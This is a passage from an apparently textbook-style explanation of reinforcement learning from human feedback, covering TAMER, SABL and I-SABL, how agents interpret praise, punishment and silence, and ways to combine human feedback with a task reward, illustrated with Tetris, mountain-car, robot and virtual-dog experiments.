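| 0.60–0.75 s | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75–0.90 s | 0.08 | 0 |

If the car switched from accelerating left to accelerating right 0.45 seconds before the trainer pressed the positive key, the wider window gives accelerating left 58% of the credit and accelerating right 42%. The narrower window gives accelerating right 62.5%. The action that gets more credit therefore depends on a guess about the trainer's reaction time. A wrong guess probably does less harm when the trainer responds often and at varying points in the movement than when the trainer presses a key only as the car changes direction. The method also assumes that each key press refers to a single time step. Knox and Stone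 accepted that this would sometimes be false, but they expected little harm because the credit is spread over recent steps anyway.

The 2009 version combines the recent steps into one example by averaging their features, weighted by credit, and corrects the model's prediction for this average towards $h$. Later versions label each step separately with the sum of its shares of all the signals that came soon afterwards. With the wider window, a single +1 gives the step at 0.30–0.45 seconds a label of 0.25, and a second press a moment later adds to it. A trainer with only two keys can therefore express strong approval by pressing one repeatedly in quick succession.

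### Tetris, a car and a robot

Nine people trained the Tetris agent, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science. After two practice runs, the agents they trained from scratch cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth, because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. The instructions, which Knox and Stone published on the *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), put the length of the real session at about 15 minutes. (This was an estimate given in advance. Participants also competed for a prize of Russian vodka or a good dinner, so they had some reason to try hard.)

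Knox and Stone compared these agents with published results for agents that learned from the game score:

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed for peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

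TAMER was far ahead after three games, but three of the four alternatives eventually beat it by factors of about 50 to 9,000. Its early lead came partly from the trainers, who already had an idea of good Tetris, while the other agents had to discover from the score that holes are bad. TAMER is designed to use that knowledge, so the table doesn't show that it is a more efficient learning rule. The table also counts games but not people's time. A genetic algorithm can play 3,000 games overnight with nobody watching, so learning from three supervised games is an advantage only when each attempt is expensive, as with a robot that can break.

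TAMER's low peak performance in Tetris probably has more to do with the model than with the trainers. Knox and Stone suspected the small incremental updates with a constant step size, which had also worked poorly for other Tetris learners. They also considered that a weighted sum of the features might be too crude to represent a person's feedback, even though it can represent an excellent policy, since some of the best players in the table used similar features.

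Mountain car allowed a more direct comparison. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes; the first agent was for practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two with Sarsa, a standard algorithm closely related to Q-learning, which used the same features and learned from a task reward of −1 per time step. They tuned one version of Sarsa to do well over 3 episodes and another over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and were about level with it afterwards. Over all 20 episodes, they needed less total time than either version. Agents from the best five trainers stayed ahead of both versions, while those from the worst five ended up somewhat behind the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

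This comparison leaves out preparation on both sides. Sarsa's settings came from a search with at least fifty rounds of adjustment, which its episode count does not include. The trainers had a practice run and were instructed in writing to drive the car themselves beforehand until they had a clear idea of the fastest way up. They therefore learned to do the task before giving feedback on it, although evaluative feedback in principle only requires a person to recognise good behaviour.

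Knox, Stone and Breazeal applied TAMER to a physical robot called Nexi, which could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. Nexi sensed the distance and direction of an object that the trainer moved around the room. The model predicted feedback for an action by averaging the labels of the most similar situations in which Nexi had taken that action, instead of using a weighted sum. It also pulled the predictions towards 0 so that a few early punishments would not stop Nexi from ever trying an action again. Knox taught Nexi five behaviours with the same algorithm, including approaching the object, stopping at a conversational distance from it, and turning away. Teaching Nexi to approach the object took 27.3 minutes of active training.

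Results from a single expert trainer are weak evidence of how other people would fare, but the failures are informative. Nearly all unsuccessful sessions failed because the trainer was mistaken about what Nexi was doing or sensing. Nexi took time to move visibly after choosing an action, so feedback could be credited to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues made each action last 1.5 to 2.5 seconds to give the trainer a clear target. The cameras also lost sight of the object when it moved out of range, and Nexi then kept acting on the object's last known position without the trainer noticing. A delay distribution cannot correct for this mismatch between the situation the trainer is judging and the one the robot is responding to. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever Nexi could not locate the object.

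### Planning over the feedback model

The agent doesn't have to use the learned model $\hat H$ myopically. It can treat the predictions as rewards and plan over them with any discount factor. Knox and Stone noticed in their 2015 article that earlier systems that learned from human feedback had all discounted the future more heavily than was usual for their field. Cobot used a discount factor of 0.7, whereas designers who write their own reward functions rarely go below 0.9. They tested whether there was a good reason for this.

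Knox and Stone took the 19 feedback models already learned from the mountain-car trainers and had an agent maximise the predicted feedback at various discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, and at 0.99, 18 did. Agents that collected more predicted positive feedback generally performed worse. This is consistent with the reward cycles in the corridor, but the trainers had taught a myopic agent and might have responded differently to one that planned ahead.

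Knox and Stone also ran the experiment live. Online participants trained a simulated robot to find its way through a 30-cell maze whose shortest route was 19 steps. Each robot used one of five discount factors between 0 and 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The feedback models from 35 of the 42 trainers had at least one positive reward cycle, as did half of the models even among trainers who gave more punishment than praise.

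Trainers seemed to adapt their feedback. At a discount factor of 0, every trainer gave more praise than punishment, but at 0.99 and above most gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had any effect on the robot. This adaptation seems to conflict with the findings of Ho and colleagues, whose trainers hardly reduced their praise for intermediate steps when it backfired. The two results may be compatible, since a trainer can punish more overall and still praise the steps that make up a loop.

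The planning agent in the maze was VI-TAMER, named after value iteration, a standard planning method. While TAMER learns $\hat H$ from the trainer, a second process repeatedly recalculates the value of every cell:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Bigl[\hat H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

The agent takes the action that makes the bracketed expression largest. In the maze, it updated its value estimates for all 30 cells about 40 times during each 0.8-second step, so its plan was always close to the best one for the current feedback model. When $\gamma = 0$, the sum disappears and VI-TAMER becomes ordinary TAMER.

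When the robot went back to the start after each success, as in the endless corridor, planning no longer did harm but didn't help much with the task itself. A discount factor of 0.99 produced the highest share of fully successful trainers, but the differences among 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 were not statistically significant.

The advantage of planning appeared when the situation changed after training. Knox and Stone placed successfully trained robots in ten cells off the usual route. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the goal from all ten, and robots with lower discount factors managed it less often. Then they blocked the usual route near the goal. Nine of the 19 robots trained at 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0 or 0.7. (Robots with different discount factors may have wandered into the test cells to different extents during training, which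 muddies the first comparison.)

Suppose the corridor has an extra cell behind the start, where the dog has never been, so $\hat H$ is 0 for both actions there. The myopic dog has no preference between them. A planning dog with a discount of 0.95 in the endless corridor values the start at 20, since every step forward from there earns praise. Stepping forward from the new cell is therefore worth 0.95 × 20 = 19, while staying put for a step is worth 0.95 × 19 ≈ 18. The planning dog steps forward because that leads back to the route the trainer approved.

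VI-TAMER can do this only if the agent knows the transition function, the task does not end at the goal, and the state space is small enough to update in full repeatedly. The last condition is the hardest to meet outside a maze. When Knox and Stone replaced the full sweeps with a search from the robot's current cell, the median number of steps before the robot first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. Their explanation is that all values start at 0 and most feedback is positive, so visited cells look better than unvisited ones. The robot therefore stays among the cells it has visited, and the trainer has no chance to praise steps near the goal.

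Better planning can even hurt performance. In a version of the maze with an added pit, where reaching the pit or the goal ended the episode, robots with the limited search succeeded more often than robots with the full sweeps. Knox and Stone suspected that the weaker planners were less likely to find the loops in which they could collect praise forever. They recommended myopic learning for practical use and left planning over human feedback as a research problem.

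### Actions on a continuous scale

A TAMER agent compares its predictions for all available actions, which is impossible if an action is a steering angle or a motor force that can take any value. Vien, Ertel and Chung (2013), in *Learning via human feedback in continuous state and action spaces*, solve this with ACTAMER, an actor-critic version of TAMER. In an actor-critic algorithm, one function (the actor) picks actions and another (the critic) scores them. The model of the trainer's feedback can serve as the critic. Each update then shifts the actor towards actions with a higher predicted score, so the agent never has to search through all of them. Like other methods that improve in small steps, ACTAMER can settle on an action that is better than similar actions but not the best overall.

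People successfully trained ACTAMER agents on mountain car and on balancing a pole on a moving cart, both with continuous actions. Vien and colleagues also combined the feedback with a task reward. For the same reason, the software platform CREW uses an actor-critic design in its version of Deep TAMER, a later neural-network variant of TAMER.

### Feedback must not depend on the agent's policy

$H$ takes only the state and the action as inputs, not the agent's current policy or recent record. TAMER therefore assumes that the trainer gives the same feedback for stepping forward from the start whether the dog is a beginner or has done it perfectly fifty times. The method relies on this assumption whenever it compares two actions, because the predictions may come from different stages of training. If the trainer's standards changed in between, the predictions are on different scales.

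Knox and Stone doubted from the beginning that people were so consistent. In 2009 they called $H$ a moving target and conjectured that trainers expect better play for the same praise as the agent improves. They also told the Tetris trainers that, if the agent wasn't making the desired move, they could punish more often and praise less until it did, and then reward that move heavily. A trainer who follows this advice may punish a middling placement early on and let the same placement pass later.

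TAMER handles changes in a trainer's feedback by learning incrementally, so that recent feedback gradually overrides old feedback. This works well when a trainer becomes stricter. For example, the trainer may at first praise a dog for creeping forward. When the trainer starts to punish creeping, the feedback TAMER predicts for it falls, and the dog tries trotting.

Fading praise is harder to handle. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for trotting and still predicts 0.2 for creeping, based on feedback from the first few minutes. The dog now trots reliably, and the trainer stops commenting. The dog keeps trotting if silence changes nothing, but if silence counts as 0 and the learning rate is 1/2, two quiet steps lower the prediction for trotting to 0.125. The dog then goes back to creeping, because the agent only updates actions it takes and so still predicts 0.2 for creeping. A trainer who is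 still watching can punish the creeping, but one who wants to leave has to switch learning off first. Nexi's remote control had a button for that.

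## Categorical feedback: what praise, punishment and silence reveal

A TAMER agent treats every trainer's silence alike, whether it ignores silence or counts it as a 0. But silence from a trainer who praises every good step suggests a mistake, while silence from one who only scolds means the agent is doing well. *Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues) argues that a 0 is ambiguous. It is better than −1, so the agent could keep doing the same thing, but it is worse than +1, so the agent could also look for something better. Praise is also hard to convert into a number, because if "ok" is worth +1, "good" could just as well be worth +3 or +17.

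SABL treats praise, punishment and silence as three possible messages rather than as values on a scale. Interpreting them requires a model of how the trainer chooses among them.

### A model of the trainer

The trainer has a target policy in mind, with one correct action for each situation. After the agent acts, the trainer judges whether the action was correct and gets this wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the error rate. The trainer then decides whether to respond at all. An action that seems correct earns praise with probability $1-\mu^+$ and silence with probability $\mu^+$. An action that seems incorrect earns punishment with probability $1-\mu^-$ and silence with probability $\mu^-$. Together, these rules give the probability of each message:

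| Message | If the action is correct | If the action is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | $(1-\epsilon)(1-\mu^+)$ | $\epsilon(1-\mu^+)$ |
| Punishment | $\epsilon(1-\mu^-)$ | $(1-\epsilon)(1-\mu^-)$ |
| Silence | $(1-\epsilon)\mu^+ + \epsilon\mu^-$ | $\epsilon\mu^+ + (1-\epsilon)\mu^-$ |

The expression for silence has two terms because a trainer who gives no response may have judged the action correctly or misjudged it.

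The two silence rates describe the training strategy. A balanced trainer usually responds to both correct and incorrect actions, so both rates are below one half. A reward-focused trainer usually praises correct actions and stays silent after mistakes. A punishment-focused trainer usually punishes mistakes and stays silent after correct actions. An inactive trainer rarely responds.

### One update, with numbers

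Loftin and colleagues tested SABL with a virtual dog that guards a cornfield. Every two seconds a rat appears at one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog runs up, down, left or right. The trainer wants it to run towards the rat. The dog doesn't know that some of the twelve points lie on the same side, so it has to learn the right direction for each one separately.

Suppose a rat appears on the left for the first time. Each direction has a probability of 0.25 of being the correct one, and the error rate is 0.1. The dog runs left, and the trainer praises it. If left is correct, praise had a probability of $0.9(1-\mu^+)$. If another direction is correct, it had a probability of $0.1(1-\mu^+)$. Bayes' rule multiplies each direction's old probability by the probability of the message and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The factor $1-\mu^+$ cancels, which leaves

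$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.25}{0.9 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.1 \times 0.25} = 0.75$$

Now suppose the trainer says nothing. If the trainer is strongly reward-focused, with $\mu^+ = 0.1$ and $\mu^- = 0.9$, the probability of silence is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after a correct action and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 after an incorrect one. The probability of left falls to 0.18/(0.18 + 3 × 0.82) ≈ 0.07. If the trainer is punishment-focused, the two silence probabilities are swapped, and the probability of left rises to 0.60.

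| Response when the dog runs left | Left | Each other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Punishment | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Silence, reward-focused trainer | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Silence, punishment-focused trainer | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Silence, balanced trainer with equal silence rates | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The next time a rat appears there, the dog runs in the direction with the highest probability. Silence from the reward-focused trainer is therefore nearly as useful to the dog as punishment.

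The strength of praise and punishment depends only on the error rate, so the trainer's strategy matters only when the trainer is silent, and then only through the ratio of the two silence rates. For example, a trainer who stays silent after 5% of the actions that seem correct and 45% of those that seem incorrect counts as balanced, because both rates are below one half. This trainer is silent less often than the previous one, but the ratio is still 1 to 9, so each silence again lowers the probability of left to 0.07.

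### Inferring the strategy

SABL requires the silence rates before training starts, and a designer rarely knows them. Setting them equal is safe but discards all the information in silence. I-SABL (Inferring SABL) estimates the trainer's strategy during training. If the dog has already learned from praise which way to run for some rats, it can compare how the trainer reacted to right and wrong runs for those rats, then use the result to interpret the trainer's silence for the others.

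The difficulty is that the dog is uncertain about the policy and the strategy at the same time. With twelve observations and four actions there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible policies, too many to score one by one after every rat. I-SABL uses expectation maximisation, a standard method for estimating one unknown when it depends on another. After each response, the agent

1. starts from a random guess at the target policy;
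2. treats that guess as true and works out how well each combination of silence rates would explain the whole history of responses;
3. picks the best action for every observation, averaging over the silence rates according to how well they did;
4. repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

All combinations of silence rates count as equally likely at the outset. Loftin and colleagues show that the third step reduces to a simple score. For observation $o$ and action $a$, let $n^+$, $n^-$ and $n^0$ be the number of times the action met with praise, punishment and silence. The new policy is

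$$\lambda(o) = \arg\max_a \bigl[\alpha\,(n^+_{o,a} - n^-_{o,a}) + \beta\, n^0_{o,a}\bigr]$$

After division by a factor that the two weights share, which doesn't affect the choice, they are

$$\alpha = \ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} \qquad \beta = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{(1-\epsilon)\mu^+ + \epsilon\mu^-}{\epsilon\mu^+ + (1-\epsilon)\mu^-}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over silence rates from the third step. The weight $\alpha$ is the value of one praise or punishment, and it grows as the trainer makes fewer errors. At an error rate of 0.1 it is 2.2. The weight $\beta$ is the value of one silence. It is negative if the history suggests a reward-focused trainer, positive if it suggests a punishment-focused one and close to 0 if silence seems to follow correct and incorrect actions equally often. It always lies between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, so a silence never counts for more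 than an explicit signal.

Suppose the trainer has praised the dog four times for running the right way and stayed silent all four times it ran another way for the same rats. Then $\beta$ is about −1.3, so a silence counts for more than half as much as a punishment. If a rat appears at a new point and the trainer stays silent after the dog's first guess, that direction scores −1.3 and the three untried directions score 0, so the dog tries one of those next time.

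I-SABL can't yet interpret the trainer's silence at the first rat. If the trainer has only been silent, the history fits a dog that gets everything right under a punishment-focused trainer as well as it fits a dog that gets everything wrong under a reward-focused one.

### How people train

Loftin and colleagues ran two studies with volunteers recruited from a university and online dog-training communities. They classified each training session by the share of correct and incorrect actions that got no response. They also ran studies on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In these studies, the learner could look like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

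| Strategy | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions, all four appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The high share of reward-focused sessions among volunteers is due in large part to recruitment. One of the communities they came from was a Facebook group about positive-reinforcement training, and in the first study people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. The Mechanical Turk figures may instead understate the reward-focused share. Loftin and colleagues counted those sessions only if the learner got at least half its policy right, and they randomly assigned either I-SABL or a version of SABL that ignores silence. Reward-focused trainers had more difficulty teaching the version that ignores silence,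 so the cut-off probably removed more reward-focused sessions than balanced ones. The true mix for ordinary users could be anywhere between the two sets of figures, but almost nobody relied on punishment alone.

The learner's appearance made no significant difference. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% in the matching sessions without the cry. Loftin and colleagues conclude that the cry influenced trainers, but they found no significant difference between conditions, so this is weak evidence at most.

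They also estimated the error rate from the explicit signals, getting 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 in the first Mechanical Turk study. The cut-off may have lowered the second figure, since careless trainers tend to produce bad learners. Some participants said they had hit the wrong button or responded too late. With four equally likely actions, a single praise raises the praised action's probability to 0.78 at the first error rate and to 0.90 at the second.

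### SABL and I-SABL against other learners

The first volunteer study compared SABL, which assumed a balanced trainer, with two learners that treat feedback as a number. Both count praise as +1 and punishment as −1, keep an average for each observation and action, and choose the action with the highest average. M−0 ignores silence, as TAMER does, while M+0 counts it as 0, as Cobot did. The dog reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with M−0 and 19% with M+0. SABL also needed significantly fewer steps to get three quarters of the policy right.

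That gap is surprisingly large, given that this version of SABL also ignores silence. If the trainer gives one signal per action, SABL and M−0 should mostly make the same choices, since both repeat an action after praise and try another after punishment. But when the trainer presses a button several times for one action, M−0 adds up the presses, while SABL counts only the last. If a trainer presses the praise button five times for a wrong action, M−0 gives that action an average of 5 and needs six single punishments to bring it below 0. SABL needs only two to outweigh the praise. If the trainer hits the wrong button and immediately corrects it, the two presses cancel out under M−0, but SABL keeps the correction. Much of SABL's lead may come from this rule, which a designer could easily add to a numeric learner.

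The two numeric learners also lack most of what makes TAMER useful, because they don't generalise from one situation to another or spread credit over recent actions. Neither ability would have helped much here, since the twelve observations were unrelated and there was a clear pause for each response. But the result is only weak evidence of how SABL would compare with TAMER in Tetris or on a robot.

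The sample is a further weakness. Of the 126 people who took part, 55 never finished training a dog, and the analysis covers only sessions that the trainer ended by pressing a button. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* reports that 51 of the other 71 trained at least two dogs. The unpaired tests treat sessions by the same person as independent, so the reported significance is probably somewhat too strong, though a difference of 53% to 17% would likely remain significant under a stricter test.

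The second volunteer study is better evidence about silence because it compared I-SABL with SABL, which differ mainly in whether they learn from silence. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. They were about equally fast at getting three quarters of the policy correct, but I-SABL was faster after that. This is to be expected, since I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can interpret silence.

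SABL's success rate fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second. Loftin and colleagues attribute this to the trainers, more of whom had experience with dogs. In the second study, 62 of 83 sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, compared with 64 of 144 in the first. A rough calculation shows how ignoring silence slows learning with such trainers. Suppose the trainer makes no errors, praises every correct action and never punishes. A dog that ignores silence and guesses at random needs four tries on average to find the right direction for a rat, because it may repeat its mistakes, while one that rules out a direction after each silence needs two and a half. For twelve rats, that is 48 tries compared with 30. The numeric learners didn't take part in the second study, so nobody knows how they would have done with these trainers.

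Tests with simulated trainers gave similar results under more varied conditions, with up to 20 observations and an error rate of 0.2. I-SABL's advantage over balanced SABL grew as the difference between the two silence rates increased, and I-SABL did about as well as SABL when the rates were equal. The simulated feedback came from the model that both algorithms assume, so these tests show that the inference works when the model is right, but not whether people fit the model.

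### From single choices to whole tasks

In the cornfield, the dog's choice has no effect on which rat comes next. This makes the task a contextual bandit, so neither the trainer nor the agent has to plan ahead. In most tasks, the agent's actions affect which state comes next, and there may be far too many states for a trainer to give feedback on each one.

Loftin and colleagues handle such tasks with an idea from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain evidence about good behaviour. That evidence is usually demonstrations, but here it is feedback. The agent begins with a list of tasks the trainer might have in mind, each with its own reward function, and computes the best policy for every one. It then applies the SABL update to the tasks instead of single actions, so praise for a step raises the probability of every task for which that step was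 right.

Suppose the trainer wants the dog in the corridor to go to either the goal or the start. The probability that the trainer has the goal in mind rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after one "good dog" for stepping forward from the start cell, assuming an error rate of 0.1. The dog can then also infer what to do in the middle cell, where it has had no feedback. It won't walk back and forth for praise, because the reward function it has inferred gives a reward only at the goal.

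The test was a simulated grid of 15 by 15 cells with 48 possible goals and two kinds of obstacle, either, both or neither of which the agent might have to avoid. That makes 48 × 4 = 192 tasks. I-SABL considered every combination of a task with one of three strategies (balanced, reward-focused or punishment-focused). With an error rate of 0.05, the agent needed the following number of steps on average before the right policy became the most probable:

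| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, assumes balanced | SABL, assumes reward-focused | SABL, assumes punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

Learning is fast for a grid of 225 cells because each response gives information about many cells at once. I-SABL performs almost as well when it isn't given the trainer's strategy in advance, although the confidence intervals are wide (44 ± 12 steps, for example). It needed only 15 explicit signals from the punishment-focused trainer, compared with 54 from the reward-focused one. As the agent improves, a punishment-focused trainer responds less often, and I-SABL treats the silence as approval. But only 6 of the 227 volunteer sessions had such trainers.

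Assuming the opposite strategy is far worse than assuming none. Suppose the dog in the cornfield expects a punishment-focused trainer but has a reward-focused one. When it runs the wrong way and hears nothing, the probability it assigns to that direction being correct rises to 0.60. After the same thing happens again, the probability rises to 0.87. Explicit feedback doesn't correct the mistake on average, because with the rates used earlier, this trainer punishes a wrong action 9% of the time and mistakenly praises one just as often, so the two cancel out.

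MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues used the same approach in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* to teach a simulated robot the meaning of English commands such as "take the blue chair to the yellow room". The command gives each possible task a starting probability. The robot pursues the most probable task and switches if the trainer's responses make another one more likely. In one run, the trainer could only punish. The robot misunderstood two of the seven training commands and got no explicit feedback on the other five. It still carried out four of five test commands correctly and corrected itself on the fifth after a single punishment.

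The robot could learn so much from silence because the researchers had set the silence rates to match the trainer's strategy. With their values of 0.7 for correct actions and 0.05 for incorrect ones, silence is about five and a half times as probable after a correct action as after an incorrect one. The only trainer was one of the researchers, so the run shows what silence can convey when the agent knows the trainer's strategy, but not how often ordinary users would convey as much.

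The agent has to plan for every task on its list, which becomes impossible as environments grow. It also can't learn a task that isn't on the list. If the trainer in the grid wants the agent to patrol between two goals, the probabilities still add up to 1 over the 192 listed tasks, so the agent settles on the closest match, even if it's a poor one. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) still lists as unsolved the problem of getting an agent to recognise when its representation can't express what the person is trying to teach.

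### Trainers who do not fit the model

SABL and I-SABL assume that a trainer's silence rates stay the same throughout a session. When Loftin and colleagues split each session of the first study in half, the trainer's strategy was the same in both halves in 85% of sessions. The most common change, in 7% of sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced, perhaps because trainers began to punish mistakes once the dog mostly got things right. Comparing the two halves misses gradual changes. One participant described rewarding every correct response at first, then rewarding only some at random as the dog improved.

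That habit causes the same problem for SABL that fading praise causes for TAMER. Suppose SABL assumes a reward-focused trainer, and two praises have raised the probability of the right direction to 0.96. If the trainer then stops giving feedback, three silences are enough to make that direction slightly less probable than each of the others, and the dog abandons it. I-SABL is less fragile because silences after actions it rates as likely correct also change its estimate of the trainer's strategy. But it pools feedback from the whole session, so the trainer's early habits still affect how it interprets late silences. The model cannot represent feedback that depends on the agent's current policy, which is the kind COACH assumes.

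Silence can also mean that nobody is watching, and Zhang and colleagues mention later work that models inattentive trainers. Under SABL's model, steady inattention does limited damage. If the strongly reward-focused trainer looks away half the time, the silence rates become 0.55 and 0.95, and a silence lowers the probability of one of four actions from 0.25 to 0.18 instead of 0.07. I-SABL can learn such rates, but a trainer who watches closely for ten minutes and then leaves the room is much harder to deal with.

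Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested how an agent should interpret silence in another setting, the game Pac-Man. They asked 26 people to mark actions in recorded games as correct or bad, then gave this feedback to an agent that used Advise. Advise also infers a policy from discrete signals, but it normally ignores silence. The participants were silent 30% of the time, and the agent learned faster when it treated their silence as "good". This interpretation remained the better choice even with participants who had been told that the agent would take silence to mean it could have done better.

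This looks like the opposite of the cornfield results, where silence from most volunteers meant "wrong". But the recorded player was fairly competent, and Cederborg and colleagues found that marking every recorded action as good also worked better than marking every one as bad. Part of the benefit therefore came from the recordings and would have appeared whatever people meant by their silence. The result is still a reason not to assume that silence means the same thing in different tasks.

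The model also represents only how likely an action is to be correct, not how good it is. Loftin and colleagues suggest that a stronger or repeated signal could indicate that the trainer is more certain. They doubt that it reliably shows how good the action was, since people may also press harder out of frustration.

Trainers seem to grade actions when the best one is hard to identify. In *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, He, Chen and An (2020) object that I-SABL treats every action but one as equally wrong, while people often praise an action that is merely close. In their model, the probability of praise falls along a bell curve with distance from the best action. If the curve peaks at 0.9 and has a standard deviation of one position, an action one position away earns praise 55% of the time, and an action two positions away 12% of the time.

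He and colleagues tested this with 40 trainers and another dog that catches rats. The dog chose among six points along an edge, and the rat turned up at random near the best one, so the trainer couldn't be sure which point was best. They report that their method outperformed I-SABL. The task suited the method because six points in a row have an obvious distance between them. The four directions in the cornfield don't, so a designer using the bell curve there would first have to decide whether running up is closer to running left or to running down.

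## Policy feedback as labels on actions, combined with a task reward

In the cornfield, the dog could learn only from the trainer. Game-playing programs and robots often have a task reward as well, such as a score or a penalty for every second they take. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe that reward as flawless but poor in information, and human feedback as flawed but rich in information. The task reward is flawless by definition because it defines what counts as success, though a designer may still have written down the wrong goal. When there is a task reward, human feedback no longer defines the goal and is useful only if it helps the agent earn more of that reward.

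TAMER agents learned Tetris quickly and then stopped improving, while most of the agents that learned from the score started slowly but eventually played much better. An agent that learns from both human feedback and the score should start fast and keep improving, but the designer has to decide where in the learning algorithm to use the feedback.

### Four places for feedback to enter

In 2010, Knox and Stone tried eight ways to combine an already trained TAMER model $\hat H(s,a)$, which predicts the trainer's feedback, with a Sarsa agent that learns action values $Q(s,a)$ from the task reward. Knox and Stone (2012) named the four successful methods and tested them further in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*. In each method, a weight $\beta$ sets the trainer's influence.

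| Method | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learns from $R(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$ instead of the task reward $R(s,a)$ |
| Q augmentation | Uses $Q(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$ in place of $Q(s,a)$, both to choose actions and to learn |
| Action biasing | Uses $Q(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$ only to choose actions |
| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest $\hat H$ with probability $\beta$, and otherwise chooses as usual |

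Suppose the dog's experience in the corridor has given it an action value of 0.2 for stepping forward and 0.3 for stepping back, and the model predicts feedback of 0.5 for forward and 0 for back. With $\beta = 1$, action biasing compares 0.7 with 0.3, and the dog steps forward. The action values stay at 0.2 and 0.3 until the dog observes the reward that follows. If $\beta$ has shrunk to 0.1 by the next visit, the same action values give 0.25 for forward and 0.3 for back, so the dog steps forward only if experience has raised its estimate for forward in the meantime. Reward shaping instead adds 0.5 to the dog's reward for the step, so the feedback becomes part of $Q$ and the dog can no longer separate it from the task reward.

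The 2010 experiments used mountain car and feedback models of two of the 19 trainers from the earlier study, one typical and the other the best. Over 500 episodes, action biasing collected the most reward with both models, followed by control sharing. Only these two methods collected more reward than the best trainer's TAMER agent did alone. Reward shaping also did better than Sarsa. Methods that altered the agent's value function at the outset, such as by adding $\hat H$ as an extra input, did badly. Most of the successful combinations ended at a level that Sarsa alone didn't reach in 1,000 episodes.

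Guidance can be counterproductive if the agent's initial estimates are too optimistic. Sarsa alone learned best with all its estimates starting at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. Each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it explores widely by trying others. But when a trainer's model steers it to a good action, the estimate for that action drops, and the bad actions it hasn't tried look better by comparison. Starting the estimates at −120, roughly the return of a decent policy, solved this for nearly all the methods.

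In 2012, Knox and Stone added a second task, cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Action biasing and control sharing beat both Sarsa and TAMER on both tasks, in total reward and in performance at the end of the run. Reward shaping made no significant difference on cart pole, even with the best weight they tried. Methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they interfered with the learning update. Knox and Stone argue that a shaping reward is meant to guide exploration but does so only indirectly, by changing the signal from which the agent has to learn accurate values. The evidence comes from three feedback models, one of which a researcher had trained, so the ranking is plausible but hardly settled.

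For most methods, $\beta$ shrank by a fixed factor after every episode. With the 2010 factor of 0.98, it falls to 13% of its starting value after 100 episodes. This doesn't suit a trainer who steps in halfway through, so Knox and Stone made $\beta$ depend on how recently the trainer had been teaching in similar situations. It might be at 90% of its maximum near a situation the trainer has just worked on, and at 5% far from it. When the trainer leaves, $\beta$ decays everywhere. All the combined agents outperformed Sarsa on average, but each condition had only three runs and the trainer was a researcher, so the results show little more than that the idea can work.

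### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy alone

Reward shaping did worst of the four, yet it has a strong mathematical guarantee when the added reward takes the right form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add to each step the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a walk of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

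$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

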